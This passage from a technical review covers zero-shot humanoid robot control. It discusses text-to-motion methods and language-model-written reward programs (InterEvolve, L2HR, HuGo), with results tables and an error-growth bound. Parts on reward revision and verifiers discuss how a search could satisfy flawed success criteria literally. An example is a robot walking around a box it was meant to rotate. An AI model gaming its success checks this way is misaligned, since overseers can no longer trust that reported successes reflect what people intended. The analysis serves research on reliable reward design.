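The method needs motions paired with text descriptions. It uses two datasets, HumanML3D (14,616 motions with 44,970 descriptions) and KIT-ML (3,911 motions with 6,278 descriptions). Such datasets exist for human movement, but a developer who wanted to instruct an unusual robot would have to create one. RLZero needs only unlabelled images of the robot and a video model that already connects text with movement.

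On HumanML3D, the correct description was among the three closest to Text2BFM's generated motion 87.6% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the best earlier method. On KIT-ML, the figures were 90.1% and 78.1%. This measure uses an embedding model to rank the descriptions, so it could have the same weakness as RLZero's similarity scores. Training Text2BFM for text alignment might also inflate its result, but removing that objective lowered the HumanML3D figure by only about 1.4 percentage points.

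Text2BFM's motions were less realistic than those of the best earlier method, scoring 1.17 against 0.045 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real motions, where lower is better. Shvetsov and colleagues attribute this to the frozen agent, whose policies and simulated body shift the movements away from the recordings. They add that the comparison isn't on equal data, because the agent was pretrained on a separate motion dataset.

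In one of their tests, averaging all the task vectors of a motion into one, which removes the order of events, lowered the match with the description from 87.7% to 78.6% and doubled the distance from real motions. RLZero also averages over a whole video. This loses very little for lying down, but an instruction to sit and then stand would produce nearly the same vector as one to stand and then sit.

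Even with sequences, order remains difficult. Shvetsov and colleagues joined several simple descriptions with "then" and checked whether each part of the motion best matched the right description:

| Parts in the instruction | Correct order, whole instruction at once | Correct order, one part at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.5% | 67.1% |
| 4 | 32.2% | 50.9% |

Generating each part separately and blending the joins helped considerably. Some of the gain may come from the test, which used the true boundaries between parts for this method but cut the other method's motions into equal lengths.

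*Plan, Don't Pose* also derives a bound on how an error in the task vector grows while the agent acts. Let $e_t$ be the distance at step $t$ between the state the agent reaches and the one it would have reached with the correct task vectors, and let each task vector be off by at most $\delta$. If one step multiplies an existing difference in state by at most $L_s$, and turns an error in the task vector into a difference in state of at most $L_z$ times its size, then

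$$e_{t+1}\le L_s\,e_t+L_z\,\delta.$$

Both paths start from the same state, so their difference never exceeds $L_z\delta/(1-L_s)$ when $L_s<1$. With $L_z=1$, $\delta=0.1$ and $L_s=0.9$, this limit is 1. With $L_s=1.05$ instead, the bound grows without limit and reaches 261 after 100 steps.

Shvetsov and colleagues use the result to justify compression, but the argument applies to any error in the task vector, including one caused by a bad video or a faulty scorer. It suggests that the same error should do less damage in stable behaviour, such as lying down, than in a handstand, where small differences grow quickly. The bound describes the worst case and measures distance between states rather than lost reward, so a large value doesn't mean the agent has failed.

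Text2BFM avoids the scorer's errors but is limited by gaps in its paired data. Rare movements, acrobatics and actions that depend on objects remain difficult, because the recordings contain few of them or the frozen agent cannot perform them. The text network cannot add behaviours for which the agent has no task vector.

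## Trials in which a language model writes rewards for a frozen policy

Unlike RLZero and Text2BFM, InterEvolve (Xu and colleagues, October 2026) scores stored states against the instruction. It does this with code that a language model writes and then revises after simulated attempts. It is the closest existing trial to the full chain from instruction to scored reward to task vector to frozen policy.

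### From reward program to task vector

The robot is a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes its reward programs, which have up to three stages each. The final program for placing a box on a table has two stages and seven tunable numbers. The first stage rewards holding the box above about 0.85 metres and moving it towards the target, and it penalises speed. When the box is close enough to the target, the program switches to the second stage, which rewards letting go and standing still.

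Fifty times a second, the system runs the current stage's reward code on about 50,000 stored states of the robot and a box. It then computes a new task vector from the scores $\hat r_n$ and the backward features $B(s_n)$, using the exponential weighting introduced earlier:

$$z\;\propto\;\sum_n \hat r_n\,e^{\beta \hat r_n}\,B(s_n)$$

The next stage begins when the current stage's end condition is met. The code can also read the current state, so if the target is on the left, stored states in which the box moves left score highly.

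### A few states can decide the behaviour

This exponential, or softmax, weighting depends almost entirely on the highest scores, whereas least squares fits all of them. With $\beta=10$, a state with a reward of 1 has a weight of about 22,000, as much as 297 states with a reward of 0.5. If faulty code gives one state a reward of 1.5 instead of 1, that state counts as much as 223 states correctly scored 1. In the earlier least-squares example, with 50 features and 10,000 samples, an error of 1 in one state's score changed the fitted score for that state by only 0.005.

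Penalties have little effect on their own. The expression $\hat r e^{\beta\hat r}$ never falls below $-1/(e\beta)$, which is −0.037 at $\beta=10$, so even a very bad state hardly pushes the task vector away from it. A penalty works only by lowering the score of a state that would otherwise rank near the top. The scale of the rewards also matters, unlike with least squares, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

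Xu and colleagues measured the concentration on a task in which the robot may move a box only with its feet. They kept one reward program fixed and varied $\beta$ and the number of stored states. Kicking is rare in the training data, so they added kicking states to the pool.

| $\beta$ | Stored states | States carrying 90% of the weight | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 45,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 50,000 | 28,674 | 15.6% |
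| 3 | 50,000 | 10,655 | 35.9% |
| 10 | 50,000 | 2,077 | 59.4% |
| 30 | 50,000 | 3 | 28.1% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2,815 | 65.6% |
| 10 | 200,000 | 170 | 14.1% |

The third column averages over the whole attempt, so it overstates how many states usually share the weight. At $\beta=10$ with 50,000 states, the weight was spread over about ten states at most moments and over thousands briefly during contact. One wrongly scored state among those ten could supply a tenth of the task vector. Storing more states doesn't reliably help, as the last row shows, probably because a larger collection contains more extreme scores, which the exponential weights heavily.

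With exact rewards, Tu and colleagues found that the same weighting earned more reward than least squares. Nobody has compared the two methods on rewards written by a language model. The $\beta=0$ row doesn't provide that comparison, because it is a plain weighted average, not a least-squares fit.

### How errors in code differ from errors in perception

Some of a vision-language scorer's errors are random and largely average out. Reward code reads exact positions and velocities from the simulator, so none of its errors are random. If the code omits a condition, every stored state that should have failed that condition gets the wrong score, and those states are usually similar. The agent's features often include the same variables that the code reads, so they can represent the mistake.

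One lesson in InterEvolve's library of past programs is an example of an omitted condition. A reward for the box's height alone would select states in which the box is flying through the air, so the programs multiply the height by a measure of hand contact. In the table-placing program, a box in the robot's hands scores 1.46 on this term, while a raised box with the hands half a metre away scores 0.12. Without the multiplication, both would score 1.46.

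Variable names can also be misleading. The variable called hand contact is $e^{-5d}$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from hand to box, so it still equals 0.61 when the hand is 10 centimetres away.

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied such faults in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*. They had GPT-4o, now an old model, write rewards for three simulated tasks: delivering supplies, moving apples and eggs to a sink, and making a salad. Each instruction included a preference about how to do the task, such as alternating between apples and eggs. The model wrote 24 candidate rewards for each setting. They trained policies on those that ran, using ordinary reinforcement learning, so the faults are in the reward code rather than in a zero-shot agent.

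Some candidates referred to variables that did not exist, usually because the preference depended on what the robot had delivered last and the state did not record it. Others ran but did the wrong thing:

- A bonus for picking up the same kind of item as the last delivery compared each item with a placeholder value of −1. No item has that number, so the bonus never applied.
- A penalty for passing near a stool applied only at the moment of picking up or putting down an egg, so the robot did not avoid the stool on the way.
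- A bonus for alternating between apples and eggs rewarded any attempt to pick up or put down, without checking which object was involved.
- Code for the salad task swapped the two coordinates. When the agent acted on the counter above it, the code checked the square to its left.

The bonus that never applies adds zero to every stored state, so a zero-shot agent would behave as if that part of the instruction were missing. The swapped coordinates would reward the same wrong states every time, and more data would not remove the error.

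The proposed method, L2HR, has the model write separate rewards for choosing subtasks and for carrying them out, and passes the current and previous subtask to the reward code. The table shows how many of the policies that completed the task also fully followed the preferences.

| Task | One reward for everything | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering supplies | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Apples and eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
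| Salad | 10.0% | 92.9% |

These percentages leave out candidates that failed to run or prevented the robot from finishing the task. For the supplies, they imply that only 13 of the 24 candidates with separate rewards ran and let the robot finish.

Qian and colleagues prove that a reward based only on the current state and action cannot express some preferences about order, because it cannot depend on which history led to that state. A reward computed over stored states has the same limit, and InterEvolve's stages avoid it by tracking what has already happened. On the salad task, a single reward written by an expert produced the preferred order every time, so this limit does not explain why only one of the model's single rewards did.

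Weighting errors are harder to see in the code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward program for a small grid world that added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. Softmax weighting gives some protection here, because the exponential that exaggerates one large error also suppresses many small ones. In a plain weighted average, 20,000 stored walking states with a stray reward of 0.02 would have as much total weight as 400 goal states with a reward of 1. With $\beta=10$, all the walking states together would have about 2% of the weight of a single goal state.

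Errors about which variables exist are fairly easy to prevent. *Text2Touch* (2025), which has language models write rewards for a robot hand in an environment with more than 70 variables, reports far fewer code failures after listing every variable's name and type in the prompt. Wang and colleagues found no undocumented variables or invalid actions once their prompt described the whole interface. InterEvolve also lists its variables, and a checker rejects any program that uses others. These measures don't detect when a program uses a valid variable for the wrong purpose.

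### Revising the program after trying it

Eureka, an NVIDIA system from 2023, made it common to revise reward code based on training results. As Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) describe it in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, a language model such as GPT-4 read the simulator's source code and wrote a batch of reward functions. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy on each, and the language model used a text summary of the training, including the value of each reward term, to write the next batch. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on most tasks. However, a person had to define the success measure that guided the search, and each candidate needed its own training run.

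InterEvolve replaces the training run with short attempts by the frozen policy. In each round, the language model proposes several programs, and covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) tunes the numbers in each one. CMA-ES draws sets of values at random, tries them in simulation and shifts later draws towards the better sets. This takes 192 attempts per program, each lasting 14 simulated seconds. The best candidate and the current program then run from a separate set of starting positions, and the candidate replaces the current program only if its advantage is larger than the variation between runs. The next prompt includes how many attempts met each criterion and which stage caused trouble.

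Xu and colleagues tested programs on eight kinds of task, with 64 fresh starting positions for each. For comparison, they ran the model's first program and one written by a person, both on the same frozen policy and tuned with CMA-ES.

| Task | Person's program, tuned | Model's first program, tuned | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push box to a mark | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry at mid height | 0% | 40.6% | 100% |
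| Carry at chest height | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tip onto another face | 0% | 0% | 95.3% |
| Push through a gate | 0% | 25.0% | 73.4% |
| Push around an obstacle | 0% | 4.7% | 71.9% |
| Kick to a mark | 17.2% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| Lift onto a support | 29.7% | 68.8% | 92.2% |
| Average | 18.0% | 34.6% | 86.5% |

Without tuning, the person's program averaged 8.0% and the model's first program averaged 32.2%. Tuning raised the model's first program by only 2.4 points, so the weights were not its main problem. The first round of revision raised the average to 75.0%. Later rounds were uneven, and the average fell to 73.6% before the final result.

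Limiting programs to a single stage lowered the final average to 44.7%, and leaving the numbers untuned lowered it to 51.6%. Having the model write a new program each round, instead of editing the best one, gave an average of 68.9%. Testing each candidate from only one starting position gave 68.4%, and leaving the scene out of the prompt gave 78.7%.

No version sampled the same number of programs without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from feedback and how much from more tries. Experiments by Wang and colleagues give reason to doubt the contribution of feedback. In their main tests, revision after short training runs raised success on one task from 58.3% to 97.6%, but the revising model also had better instructions. When they gave the same instructions to models that wrote the reward only once, none of six comparisons showed a gain from revision that remained statistically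 significant after correction for multiple testing. Choosing the best of four independent attempts was also competitive with revision.

Stored programs help with new tasks that combine old ones. With the full library, the search succeeded in eight of ten attempts at moving a box between supports, four of ten at stacking boxes, and five of ten at carrying, placing and then kicking a box. Without the library, it succeeded in one of thirty attempts. The stored programs almost never solved the last task without changes, so the search had to adapt them.

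### What judges each attempt

The fixed verifier checks each attempt against a list of criteria that a language model helped to write. For placing a box, one criterion requires the box to end within 0.3 metres of the target, and another requires the hands to be more than 0.35 metres from it. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every criterion. Standing still meets about half of them, so the share of criteria met is a poor measure of success.

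The verifier uses exact positions from the simulator, so a confusing camera angle cannot affect its result, but its criteria can still omit something the task requires. Without the criterion about the hands, a robot that froze in place still holding the box would pass. The distance criterion checks only the final frame, so on its own it would accept a box sliding past the target at that moment.

The language model that writes the programs receives the criteria with their exact thresholds. This helps it make useful repairs, but would also help it satisfy a flawed criterion literally. A misunderstanding of the instruction could affect both the criteria and the program. The two would then agree, and the search would not find the error.

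Testing from fresh starting positions protects against lucky runs but not against gaps in the criteria. Xu and colleagues report no exploit of the verifier, but the same kind of criteria guide the search and determine the final 86.5% success rate, so an exploit would count as a success. It could also spread to later tasks, because the library stores the program as a verified example for them.

When the instruction was to rotate a box in place, the search found a program that makes the robot walk around the box while pulling it. This is a clever solution if the person cares only about the box, but the criteria left out part of the intended reward if the person wanted the robot to stay where it was and turn the box by hand.

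### Whether revision corrects both proxies

Each attempt tests the whole chain, so an error in the code, the reconstruction or the policy can show up as a failed criterion. The search can repair the behaviour without identifying the source of the error, and can even do so by making the scored reward less accurate.

In the three-state example, scores of 0, 0.6 and 0.7 for standing, fallen and kneeling made the robot fall. Raising the score for standing to 0.3 changes the reconstructed rewards to about 0.31, 0.62 and 0.68, so the robot kneels. Nobody asked the robot to stand, so this change moves the scored reward further from the intended reward, but the new error cancels the reconstruction error. A search that selects rewards only by the resulting behaviour would accept the change.

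InterEvolve found a correction of this sort for following recorded motions. The policy senses its surroundings only relative to its own body, so it cannot detect when it has drifted from the recording. The search compensated by adding a reward, recomputed as the robot moves, for moving the box back towards its recorded position. Success rose from 60% to 72%, above the 66% of a policy trained specifically to follow recordings.

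Revision can therefore correct both proxies together, as far as the verifier's criteria express what the person wants. It does not make either proxy accurate on its own, and a correction may stop working when conditions change. Xu and colleagues developed the eight programs with a large box, then ran them on three other boxes from the policy's pretraining. Average success fell to between 36% and 59%, and success at pushing the box to a mark fell from 100% to at most 25%. Adapting the programs by hand brought the averages back to between 79% and 89%, so the policy could do most of the tasks.

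### Writing the controller instead of the reward

*HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward. GPT-5.4 writes a program that reads the positions of the robot and objects and commands a walking speed, two hand positions and a body height. A frozen controller turns these commands into joint movements. This method has no task vector or reconstruction error, but the model has to specify where the robot stands, how it approaches and when it moves on to the next step.

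After a set of simulated attempts, the model examines numerical data and ten video frames from a failed one, then edits the program. A fixed success test determines whether the edit is kept. With a controller trained for the study, the best of ten independently written programs succeeded between 76% and 100% of the time on five tasks, such as pressing a button and lifting a box. Averaged over the tasks and two controllers, a single program succeeded 43.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the best of ten. The tasks differ too much from InterEvolve's for a meaningful comparison of success rates.

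With the second controller, the robot lifted the box only 24.9% of the time because its hands swept against the sides and pushed the box off its stand. The model detected the fall but did not trace it to the arms' approach. A short hint from the researchers about the geometry raised success to 72.3%. Feedback can show that an attempt failed without leading the model to the cause. InterEvolve's reports, which count failures by criterion and stage, could have the same weakness.

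A button-pressing program succeeded 90% of the time in simulation but only 20% of the time on a real robot, where the hand stopped a few centimetres short. Three accepted edits moved the commanded target further in and made the robot hold the press for longer. They raised success to 50%, 60% and finally 90%, with ten trials for each version. As in the three-state example, a deliberately inaccurate command produced the right result, but here the researchers could measure that result on the physical robot, where the error had arisen.

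### The cost, and the claim to be zero-shot

A full InterEvolve search for one task takes about 2.1 hours on one graphics card and uses 230,000 tokens. It simulates 9.5 million control steps on average, or about 53 hours of robot time. Nearly all the computing time goes into simulation rather than the language model. Choosing the best of ten programs with HuGo costs about \$11 and takes a few hours. Both methods need much less computing than Eureka, which trains a policy for every candidate reward. However, they need either a simulator that includes the objects in the task or a robot that can safely fail many times.

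Whether InterEvolve is still zero-shot depends on the definition. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses the same strict definition as Touati and colleagues, which rules out a two-hour search. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows "little or no additional computation", but a two-hour search is a stretch even under that definition. Each program does run on a zero-shot agent, because the policy's weights never change. But the result to compare with other zero-shot systems is the first program's 32.2%, not the 86.5% after revision.

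A finished program can run again without a new search, and the box-pushing program worked from most new starting positions and for most new targets. The search is too slow for replanning while the robot is acting. In the demonstrations on a physical G1, the robot replayed the task vectors from a simulated run while the policy adjusted its movements to the estimated position of the box. The reward program therefore could not respond to anything that differed from the simulation.
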